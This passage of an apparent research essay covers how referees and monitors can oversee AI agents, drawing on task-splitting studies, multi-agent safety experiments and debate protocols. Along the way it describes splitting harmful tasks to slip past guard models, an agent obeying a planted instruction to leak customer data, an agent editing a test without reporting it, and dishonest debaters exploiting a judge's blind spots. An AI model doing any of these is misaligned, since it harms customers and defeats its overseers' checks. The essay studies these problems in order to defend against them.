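Schneider showed that a monitor that only watches a program's steps can enforce nothing but safety properties. In his simplest example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file. Basin and colleagues (2012), who later refined his analysis, also count access rules that depend on earlier actions as safety properties.

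An example in *LatentRiskBench* (2026) shows why that memory matters for agents. An agent summarising customer feedback for a product team extracts customers' identities and accepts a planted instruction to share the summary outside the company. The final step, sending a summary to the requested recipient, looks ordinary by itself. The referee could recognise that step as a violation if the running record showed that the summary contained customers' identities and that the recipient was not on the approved list.

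Rules against omissions need deadlines. In Schneider's example, which concerns access to shared resources, "nobody waits forever" is a liveness property, but "nobody waits longer than a set time" is a safety property. The company could similarly require the agent to report any change to a test within twenty steps. An agent that changed a test at step 2,731 and didn't report it would then break the rule at step 2,751. Without a deadline, an agent that never reported the change would break the rule only when the run ended, so bisection would lead to the last step, whatever the agent was doing there.

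The company could also restrict what the agent does before it reports. Schneider describes a rule under which a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except provide the service. Under an equivalent rule, the billing agent could do nothing after changing a test except report the change. Any other action at step 2,732 would violate the rule. The rule can't force the agent to report, because the agent could stop working instead, but it would prevent the agent from continuing without reporting.

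A referee can check some deadlines that a monitor can't enforce. As Schneider notes, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time, so it can't prevent a program from missing a deadline set in seconds. A referee only needs reliable timestamps to recognise afterwards that the agent missed the deadline.

### Judging steps alone or with their history

People who misuse AI agents exploit judges that see only one step. They split a harmful task into parts that look harmless and have an agent carry them out separately. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argued that a defender can't detect this from individual requests and has to keep track of earlier ones.

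In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how well splitting a harmful task hides it from safety filters. They wrote 253 such tasks, such as falsifying records or stealing data, and had a language model split them into an average of six parts each. For example, a safety filter would refuse an instruction to put a backdated entry into an audit log, so one part writes the values to a file and a later part refers only to the file. Three guard models, which screen requests for harm, received each part separately and classified about 97 percent of the parts as safe.

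Six of the seven agents tested refused 88 to 96 percent of the tasks when given them whole. When given the parts one at a time, with their memory cleared in between, the same agents refused a part in only 6 to 17 percent of the tasks. They fully completed 43 to 68 percent of the split tasks and at most 3 percent of the whole ones.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared judges with and without the history. They had a language model simulate an agent carrying out 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones that other researchers had already split up. They allowed each judge to raise false alarms in at most 10 percent of the harmless runs.

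| What the judge saw and assessed | Harmful runs flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, for its action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| The whole history, for what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |

The judge that saw single messages did much better than the guard models in the other study. One likely reason is that the simulated agents often did something openly harmful before the last part of the task. In one run, the agent decides at message 25 to send a phishing email, then collects the passwords that come back and mails them to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues count a first flag as on time if it comes between the first harmful decision and the completion of the harmful goal.

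Seeing the history helped judges recognise a harmful run more than it helped them identify when the harm began. The best judge in the study raised its first flag at the right time in only half the harmful runs. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. These timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues set each judge's sensitivity using the same runs on which they scored it. A written limit avoids the timing problem, because the running record shows exactly when the agent exceeded it.

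A fault is harder to detect when a task is split across several accounts, because no single trace contains all of it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from different users and examines suspicious groups together. The researchers hid cyberattacks among harmless conversations, with a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their monitor caught 66 percent of the attacks while refusing requests in about 1.5 percent of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 percent at the same rate of false alarms. A challenger in a dispute has an easier task than either monitor if it knows which runs belong together, but a customer who has the log of only one run can't know what the other runs contributed.

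### When several agents share the work

Even agents that mean well can together produce a result that none of them would have accepted alone. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but showed less regard for safety and ethics. A follow-up paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated why.

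In one of their tasks, the agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 percent of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It can't do both. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents have to decide which goal matters more.

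In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all using the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They did the same with a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows the single agent's lead over the team on safety, in percentage points.

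| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. They had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than the single agent. Averaged over the models, the single agent caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases, but only 4 points more after adjusting for these behaviours. In the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16 percent of the gap. The adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the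 gap, because the researchers only observed them.

Having the coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, added 26 points to the share of sepsis cases caught. When the project manager also set out the safety requirements in a document, the gain rose to 32 points. In the news task, the lead alone added under 2 points, but the lead and the document together added 8.5, about two-thirds of the single agent's advantage. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

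Appointing a lead would also help a referee. If the company requires one named agent to test complete invoices before the team delivers its work, delivery without the test breaks the rule at a definite step, and the referee knows which agent was responsible. The agents also need a shared running record. With separate records, eight subagents could each send out 1,000 kilobytes, and each would appear to be well under the 5,000-kilobyte limit even though together they had sent 8,000.

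### Rules nobody wrote down

Some faults depend on what would have happened in other runs. Schneider gives the example of secret information leaking from one part of a program to another. One run may not reveal the leak, because a leak means that the output would have changed if the secret had been different. Similarly, the log of one run may not show whether the billing agent refused a refund because of the customer's nationality. A plan, too, is bad only by comparison with a better one. The company could limit the number of steps the agent may spend on a repair, but this would miss bad plans that finish within the limit.

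The largest group of remaining faults is those nobody wrote a rule for beforehand. Pramod and colleagues note that any list of forbidden behaviour is incomplete, since nobody can foresee every harmful aim. If the company had set no limit on uploads, it could propose one after the run, but the limit it chose would determine where the fault lay. A limit of 1,000 kilobytes would put the violation at step 510, and one of 7,000 would put it at step 3,510. The company could still argue that 400 uploads were too many, but the referee would have to judge them together.

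## Judging the disputed step

Once the parties have narrowed a dispute to one step, the referee has to decide whether that step was right. If it is a machine instruction, the referee executes it and gets the only possible answer. But an agent that reviews medical research may take a step such as "this study is too flawed to include", which nobody can check by execution. Two competent readers may disagree about the study, and either may change their mind the next day. To check the edit at step 2,731 of the billing run, the referee can calculate the invoice, but may first have to judge what the pricing rule means.

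### Bisection with a judgement in it

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally model steps that need human judgement as queries to an oracle, which stands in for the human judge. The program in their model is the set of instructions for the task, so a disputed step is either an instruction, which the referee executes, or a question, which the referee asks a person.

*Doubly-efficient debate* is so named because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only modestly more computation than the task itself, and the judge needs far less than the task. Earlier debate theory allowed honest debaters unlimited computation, which no real AI system has. In the new theory, the honest debater wins even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation.

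The method needs two debaters because the program can consult an oracle. A single powerful machine can prove the result of an ordinary program to a much weaker referee, but the main theorems behind such proofs are false for programs that consult an oracle. When two debaters compete, the referee can again check the result efficiently.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper applies bisection to this setting. As in the original Arbitrum protocol, the proposer alone states the midpoint and the challenger picks the half to dispute. The referee checks the one remaining step, asking the oracle at most one question. For a task of T steps that needs S units of memory, an honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T and the referee's in proportion to S log T. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The proof is the same as for ordinary programs, except that it assumes the debaters can predict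 the oracle's answers, which an honest challenger must do to find the faulty half.

The memory term is large for agent runs because the debaters exchange whole states instead of hashes. The referee of a 4,096-step run would receive about twelve states, each with the agent's full context and files. Theorem 5.3 avoids this by having the proposer write out the entire transcript and the challenger name one wrong entry, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The referee reads only those entries, and its work is proportional to *l* log T, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. This formalizes letting the billing company name step 2,731 itself.

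Theorem 5.3 belongs to a version of debate with *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. Each side may question separate copies of the other side's model, and the copies can't communicate. In practice, the referee can run several copies or clear the earlier messages from one model's context. If the supplier's debater has context showing that the dispute depends on the old amount in the test, it could claim that this amount was 90.00. A fresh copy asked only to list the amounts in the test file has no information about which answer would help the supplier. Each copy's answer can depend only on the question it receives, so the copies together behave like a transcript that nobody can change afterwards. A commitment gives the same protection for facts in the trace, so cross-examination is more useful for questions the trace doesn't answer, such as how the debater interprets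 a rule.

Both theorems assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. On that assumption the honest side wins every time.

### When people would answer differently

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer "yes" to each question with some probability, which might be the share of suitable people who would say yes. The whole task has to reach the right result at least two-thirds of the time if somebody carries it out with fresh human answers at every step.

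Their example is a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and then combine the results statistically. Most of this is routine, but whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for the oracle. At each step, the debate goes like this:

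1. The proposer states the probability of "yes". For one study, it might predict that three-quarters of people would call the study clearly flawed.
2. The proposer asks a fresh copy of the challenger for a random number between 0 and 1, and the challenger asks a fresh copy of the proposer for another.
3. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum exceeds 1. With 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.17.
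4. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the proposer records "yes", and otherwise "no". Here 0.17 is below 0.75, so the study is out.
5. The challenger may stop the debate. The referee then puts the disputed question to many people. If their share of "yes" answers is close enough to the stated probability, the proposer wins the whole debate, and if not, the challenger wins it.

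If the challenger never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the result.

The joint coin flip stops a proposer from stating honest probabilities and then always recording the convenient answer as if by chance. The flip adds a number from each party and drops the whole part of the sum. If either number is random, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and independent of the other, the result is also evenly distributed, so one honest party is enough to make the flip fair.

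The referee's poll tests whether the proposer correctly predicted people's answers. It doesn't test for any deeper flaw in the study, because this model defines a flaw entirely by what people say about it.

### Small misstatements over a long run

A poll can't reliably detect a small misstatement, and a dishonest proposer could make one at every step. Suppose a task succeeds only if all 4,096 of its judgements come out as "yes", and each has a true probability of 4,095/4,096. The task then succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If the proposer states a probability of 1 at each step, success becomes certain. Each statement is off by only 1/4,096, and a referee who asked a thousand people about one of the judgements would hear only "yes" 78 percent of the time. In general, errors of about 1/T per step can add up over T steps to a large error in the result.

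Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tasks with a condition on how sensitive the result is. Let M be the program, O the true oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every input,

|P(M gives "yes" with O) − P(M gives "yes" with O′)| ≤ K × (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any one question).

If K is 2, for example, shifting every answer's probability by one percentage point can shift the result's probability by at most two points. Any program of T steps satisfies the condition with a K of about T, but a K that large doesn't help. The method reduces the referee's work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and it is most useful if K stays constant as tasks get longer.

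Under Theorem 6.2, the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and the referee asks a number of questions proportional to K². Irving (2023) explains in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that the exact probability is unimportant as long as it exceeds one-half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome as reliable as anyone wants.

### Twenty million answers to one question

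The number of questions doesn't depend on the length of the task, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it constant when K is constant. That doesn't make it small. Their protocol sets *d* to 150K, rounded up, and has the referee collect

*r* = 192*d*² log 100

answers, where the logarithm is natural. Even with K = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million. If each answer took a minute, one disputed step would occupy a person for about 166 working years. The proposer loses if the poll differs from its stated probability by 1/(4*d*) or more, which is a sixth of a percentage point. For the caffeine study, between 74.83 and 75.17 percent of people would have to call it flawed.

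| What decides the result | K | Answers needed if the challenger stops the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 1 | 20 million |
| The majority of 4,096 judgements, each 90 percent likely to be "yes" | about 2.4 | about 115 million |
| All 4,096 judgements have to be "yes" | 4,096 | about 330 trillion |

The honest debaters do even more work, though they sample their own predictions instead of asking people. To estimate each probability closely enough, the proposer samples its prediction about 56 million times per step, or about 230 billion times over 4,096 steps.

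These constants keep the proof simple and were not tuned for practical use. The factor of 150 keeps the error from misstated probabilities below 1/150, which is stricter than necessary. With *d* = 20 and K = 1, the same proof still gives the honest side a winning chance of more than 55 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on polling error, requires only a sixth as many answers as the paper's bound. Together, these two changes reduce the number of answers from 20 million to about 59,000, although the debate must be repeated more times because the winning chance is closer to one-half.

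Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. According to Lean Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol is correct and counts the questions to the oracle, but leaves out other computing time and memory. It assumes slightly less about the program than the K-Lipschitz condition does, so its theorem is slightly stronger. It also takes its random numbers from outside instead of having the debaters produce them. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants where in doubt. The 20 million figure therefore reflects the published formula and is not an estimate of the work needed to judge a step.

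Most of the work comes from trying to reproduce an entire random computation, in which small errors could add up. A company that disputes a single step doesn't need to do this. It can agree with the supplier beforehand that a panel will decide by majority vote whether the edit at step 2,731 was acceptable. If nine in ten qualified people would object to the edit, and the panel members judge independently, a panel of five will reject it 99 percent of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, the verdict will be close to a coin toss, and a larger panel won't help much. The company would then do better to write a clearer rule for the next run.

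### How much the referee has to read

Asking only one question saves little work if the question is two million words long. Question length is a separate parameter in the theorems, *l*, and they place no useful limit on it. The design of a machine determines which few memory cells an instruction reads, but nobody has fixed in advance which parts of the trace matter for a judgement.

To judge the edit at step 2,731, a referee might need to read 1,500 words of the record, which would take six minutes. But suppose a manager's email at step 1,900 had replaced the pricing rule. A referee who saw only the old rule would judge the edit confidently and wrongly. The company, as challenger, can't be relied on to supply the email if it helps the supplier, so both parties should be able to cite passages. If the company cites the old rule and claims that nothing replaced it, the supplier can refute the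 claim by citing the email, and the referee doesn't have to search the other 2,700 steps for a replacement. This works for specific facts but helps less when the meaning of a step depends on hundreds of small exchanges.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people judge steps well in isolation. In a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that these judges flagged some invalid arguments, but that their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

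Zhang and colleagues work out what a human check has to achieve before anyone can rely on it. In their model, a person questions a single language model about a fixed claim. They describe each check by two numbers. One is *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. The other is *c*, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim gets through one check with a probability of at most

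1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by this number after each pass, and rejects the claim after a single failure. If the person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, however the model adapts its answers.

A conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting the same speaker in two rooms at once, and a check of one random requirement might have only a 1 percent chance of finding a conflict. If nine in ten checks are carried out correctly, each pass divides the score by 0.991, so reaching 20 takes 332 passes. Zhang and colleagues assume a budget of 20 checks. Even a perfect schedule has only a 12 percent chance of surviving that many if every checking error leads to a rejection. If a challenger instead says that Lee has to give a keynote from 10:00 to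 10:30 and sit on a panel from 10:15, the referee makes one comparison, which is right nine times out of ten, so a challenger who knows where the fault is saves hundreds of checks.

Dividing a check into smaller ones can also help, but only if each becomes much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two large matrices by hand. A person who does the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8 percent of the time, so they could accept a false product up to 6.2 percent of the time. They can instead run five short tests, each of which multiplies the matrices by a random list of numbers and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, these tests lower the upper bound on false acceptance to 3.3 percent, while a correct product still passes at least 91 percent of the time. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and if the full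 multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the 5 percent target.

Getting a trustworthy value for *c* is the hard part, because the bound has to hold however the evidence is presented, even if a supplier has arranged an accurate account to be confusing. An average success rate from a trial with cooperative participants doesn't establish that. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people can do such checks reliably enough. They exclude contested judgements, because a protocol can't guarantee against accepting false claims unless there is a fact about which claims are false.

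### A judge with a consistent blind spot

In doubly-efficient debate, human answers define what is correct, so a debater wins by predicting those answers, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the exact discounted total on the test invoice is 89.995. Most people would round it to 90.00, but the company's pricing rule rounds discounted totals down to 89.99. If the panel rounds up from habit, it will approve the edit that replaced 89.99 with 90.00. A panel of a thousand would approve it even more reliably. A supplier whose debater had learned this habit could exploit it in every dispute about rounding.

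Random variation between answers does less harm than consistent error, because a larger poll averages it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list consistent error as an open problem, asking whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong about a limited set of questions, chosen either by an adversary or at random.

Chen, Kalai and Xi give a partial answer in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) for tasks that tolerate some errors. They call a task ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, so a judge who is wrong about no more than that fraction still reaches the right result. They suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. This wouldn't help with the rounding rule, because the same habit would mislead every member of the panel under any wording that left out the rule. The referee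 has to see the rule, and preferably a worked example, before answering.

Robust tasks don't need a challenger. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid one because they doubt that two AI systems would be equally capable and that one of them would be truthful. In their protocol, the proposer publishes a Merkle root over all its questions and answers, then gives a short cryptographic proof that the task, with these answers, leads to the claimed result. The referee picks 2/ε of the answers at random and checks them with the oracle. If ε is 1 percent, the referee checks 200 answers, and a proposer who falsified more than 1 percent of all its answers has at most a 13 percent chance of escaping detection.

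The billing run isn't robust in this sense, because one bad edit ruins it. If the run involves one judgement per step, ε would have to be less than 1/4,096, and the referee would need more than 8,192 checks, twice as many as there are steps. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every task with an oracle, so a cleverer protocol of this kind would not avoid the problem in general. If the result depends on every answer being right, the referee has to check every answer, unless a second party can point to the bad one, in which case a single check is enough.

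### Disputes about black boxes

Some disputes are about a whole system rather than a single run. The billing company might want to know which of two suppliers' agents makes fewer mistakes, but neither supplier will reveal how its agent works. Ordinary refereed delegation doesn't work here because it requires a fully specified program and input that the referee can read in full.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) presents protocols in which two provers, at least one of them honest, help a referee choose the more accurate of two models. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction means producing the proteins, purifying them and imaging them under an electron microscope. The referee can run only one such experiment.

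In the simplest protocol, the referee draws a random sample of inputs. Both provers report each model's predictions on these inputs and the true answers. If the reports differ, the referee checks one of the differences itself and believes the prover who was right about it. The sample size depends on how close the chosen model's error rate must be to the better model's. Suppose the chosen model may make up to one and a half times as many errors as the better one, plus errors on a further 1 percent of inputs. The sample then needs about 500 inputs, up to a constant factor, and the provers need true answers for only about five.

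Random samples don't help if two excellent models differ on only a few inputs out of billions. For these cases, Canetti and colleagues use bisection over the set of inputs. Say there are 4,096 inputs and the models differ on four of them, but a dishonest prover claims they differ on three. The referee asks how many of the three are in each half of the inputs, and the prover answers one and two. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and the other prover points to it. The dishonest prover then splits that count between two smaller halves in the same way. After twelve rounds the claim concerns a single input, and the referee runs both models on it to see whether they differ. Once the referee can trust the counts, it can use them to pick inputs at random from those where the models differ, even if it could never have found those inputs unaided.

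The same procedure can settle a disagreement over a count in a single run. Suppose the supplier admits that its agent weakened three tests and the company says it weakened four. The supplier divides its three between the two halves of the run, and the company picks the half where it thinks the count is too low. They repeat this until one step remains, and the referee judges only that step.

The provers may have to run both models on every possible input to count the differences exactly. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this if the choice must be nearly optimal, however small the models' error rates are. The hard case is when each model gives an unusual answer on one randomly chosen input, which nobody can find without searching. Having the models' code wouldn't remove the need to search in general, because if it did, the same protocol could solve logic puzzles that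 computer scientists believe require exponential time. An agent can receive far too many different tasks for anyone to try them all, so only the version with random samples is practical for comparing agents.

A single check is also reliable only when the question has a definite answer. For example, an experiment on two proteins can expose a false report. But if the provers disagree about whether an agent's edit was acceptable, and a third of reviewers would say yes, asking one reviewer may discredit the honest prover. The company would need to put that question to a panel or use a test case whose answer follows from a written rule.

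## Disputing claims whose support is too large to write out

Suppose the billing agent claims in its final report that its new rounding function gives the correct total for every invoice the company could issue. The trace lists everything the agent did, but it doesn't contain a complete argument for this claim, because prices, quantities, discounts, taxes and currencies combine in more ways than anyone could test or write down. The agent may still have good reasons to believe the claim, so it could report only the conclusion and break it into smaller claims if somebody challenges it.

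Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, think experts can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's reasons may include concepts the layperson lacks and intuition built through long experience.

### Breaking down a claim on demand

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a procedure, now known as recursive debate, for such claims. The billing agent might divide its claim into one about invoices with a single discount and one about invoices with several. The challenger picks the one it believes to be false, and the agent divides that one. They repeat this until the referee can check the remaining claim, and neither side writes out the rest of the argument. The last claim might be that three items at 9.99 with a 10 percent discount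 come to 26.97.

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are 564 primes below 4,096, but suppose the proposer says there are 565. The referee asks how many are below 2,048, and the proposer correctly says 309. That leaves 256 for the upper half, which has only 255, so the challenger picks that half. After twelve rounds, the proposer is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The referee has only had to add, subtract and test that number.

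Irving and colleagues proved that a referee with limited time can settle any question in the class PSPACE if the debaters are perfect. PSPACE contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially many steps. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always knows which half contains the lie.

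The simple version also fails if the steps involve chance. A proposer could pick outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a result that would almost never happen. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this with a joint coin flip, but it requires a complete transcript.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested recursive debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they called an *obfuscated argument*, which was certainly wrong somewhere, although neither debater could find the mistake. Such an argument is so long that checking steps at random would probably miss the few false ones, and the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

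The original example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters argue about whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater can show that such factors exist without finding them. For example, if an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the remainder of 2¹⁴ is 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. More refined tests of this kind work for numbers of any size, and the honest debater can prove that they are reliable.

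The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring RSA-2048, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so halving the range down to a single number would take 1,024 rounds. An honest debater who guessed in every round would have a one in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of finding the factor.

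The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which. The referee then has two long arguments, and each debater says that the other has made a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, so it means little that nobody has found a factor. They had more trouble with physics problems, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, they believed someone could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

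The dishonest debater can follow a rough recipe. It picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It asserts this claim as support for its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

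Honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones, so rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between nearly 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

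Work on this problem has concluded that a referee can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find an error in it if its conclusion were false. This is the case if the argument is short, or if many of its claims would have to be false for its conclusion to be false.

### Why fraud proofs avoid the problem

In a fraud proof, the honest party can compute the true state at any midpoint, so it can tell which half contains the fault. This takes no more work than running the agreed program.

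The search for factors could also be a program that tries every possible divisor in turn. Two parties could agree on that program and bisect its execution, but the honest party would first have to run it, which could take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. Fraud proofs avoid obfuscated arguments because they apply only to computations that an honest party can complete. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debate could also settle claims that would take too much computation to check this way.

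Doubly-efficient debate has a similar limit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Under doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With recursive debate, it would only have to explain the parts that a reviewer questions.

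### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which the same paper sets out, keeps the breaking down of claims but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the *prover*, breaks down the claim. The challenger, or *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses which part to examine, whereas in recursive debate the challenger chooses. The debate goes like this:

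1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and an agreed rule determines whether the claim would then be true. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
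5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to item 2. When a subclaim is simple enough, the referee judges it, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover's claim is false because exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that the claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in item 4. Each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 if the referee finds the subclaim true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, it gains

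0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

It would do no better by saying that 90 percent was too high. Ten separate estimates of 90 percent, treated as independent, would imply a 35 percent chance that all ten subclaims are true, which would contradict the estimator's estimate that the main claim is certainly false. The estimator therefore has to give probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover and produces probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. A dishonest prover therefore can't predict the direction of the estimator's errors well enough to exploit them.

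An honest prover knows the true answers, so in each round it can pick the subclaim whose estimate has the largest error and say whether that estimate is too high or too low. An estimator that starts with a false estimate can keep giving false estimates until the referee judges the last subclaim, or it can switch to the truth earlier, but then its new estimates no longer match the old ones. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that the prover's gain when the error is exposed outweighs its earlier losses.

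The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for any ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, even if the errors tend to occur together. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because an error in any of them could change the conclusion. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is 4.

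An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 revision instead uses the overall probability that each answer is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the revision's authors, found and corrected the error.

With *d* rounds of breaking down claims, an honest prover with a stable argument receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and *d* is 3. A prover that always gives the wrong answer receives at most a small average reward η, which the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. A developer could therefore tell from a prover's average reward whether training had worked, but would need many debates to measure such small differences.

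The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a prover might still profit from lying about one of them. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction requires the true answers. Nobody can carry it out in practice, so training would have to find the estimator instead. The estimator's size also grows in proportion to *q* times 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

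The referee also can't accept an honest argument that is too sensitive, even if both debaters know it is right. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the original version, doubts that the protocol solves the examples in which she and Christiano first found the problem. She points out that errors accumulate in a proof where every step has to be right. Under the revised definition, ρ for such an argument equals the number of subclaims, so the protocol saves nothing over searching the whole argument.

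Irving adds in the same discussion that the two debaters need similar knowledge and abilities. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may know where the flaw is and steer the debate around it in ways the estimator can't anticipate. A company that used a small, cheap model to challenge its supplier's best model would lack the guarantee.

### Checking a subclaim at random

Later the same year, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger doesn't estimate any probabilities. It either shows that the proposer's argument is too sensitive, in which case the proposer loses, or picks a subclaim at random and continues from there.

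Their example is an AI agent doing research in the social sciences, which says that a statistical assumption is justified. The parties have agreed that it is justified if a majority of the published papers are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the agent says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 qualify, so the agent has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random finds a false report with a probability of at least 17/66, or slightly more than a quarter. For a large number of papers, two-thirds of which are said to qualify, the probability is

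(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Now suppose the agent says that only 50 of the 99 qualify. One false report would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only one time in fifty. To be certain, the challenger would have to check all 50 papers. Under the new protocol, it can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

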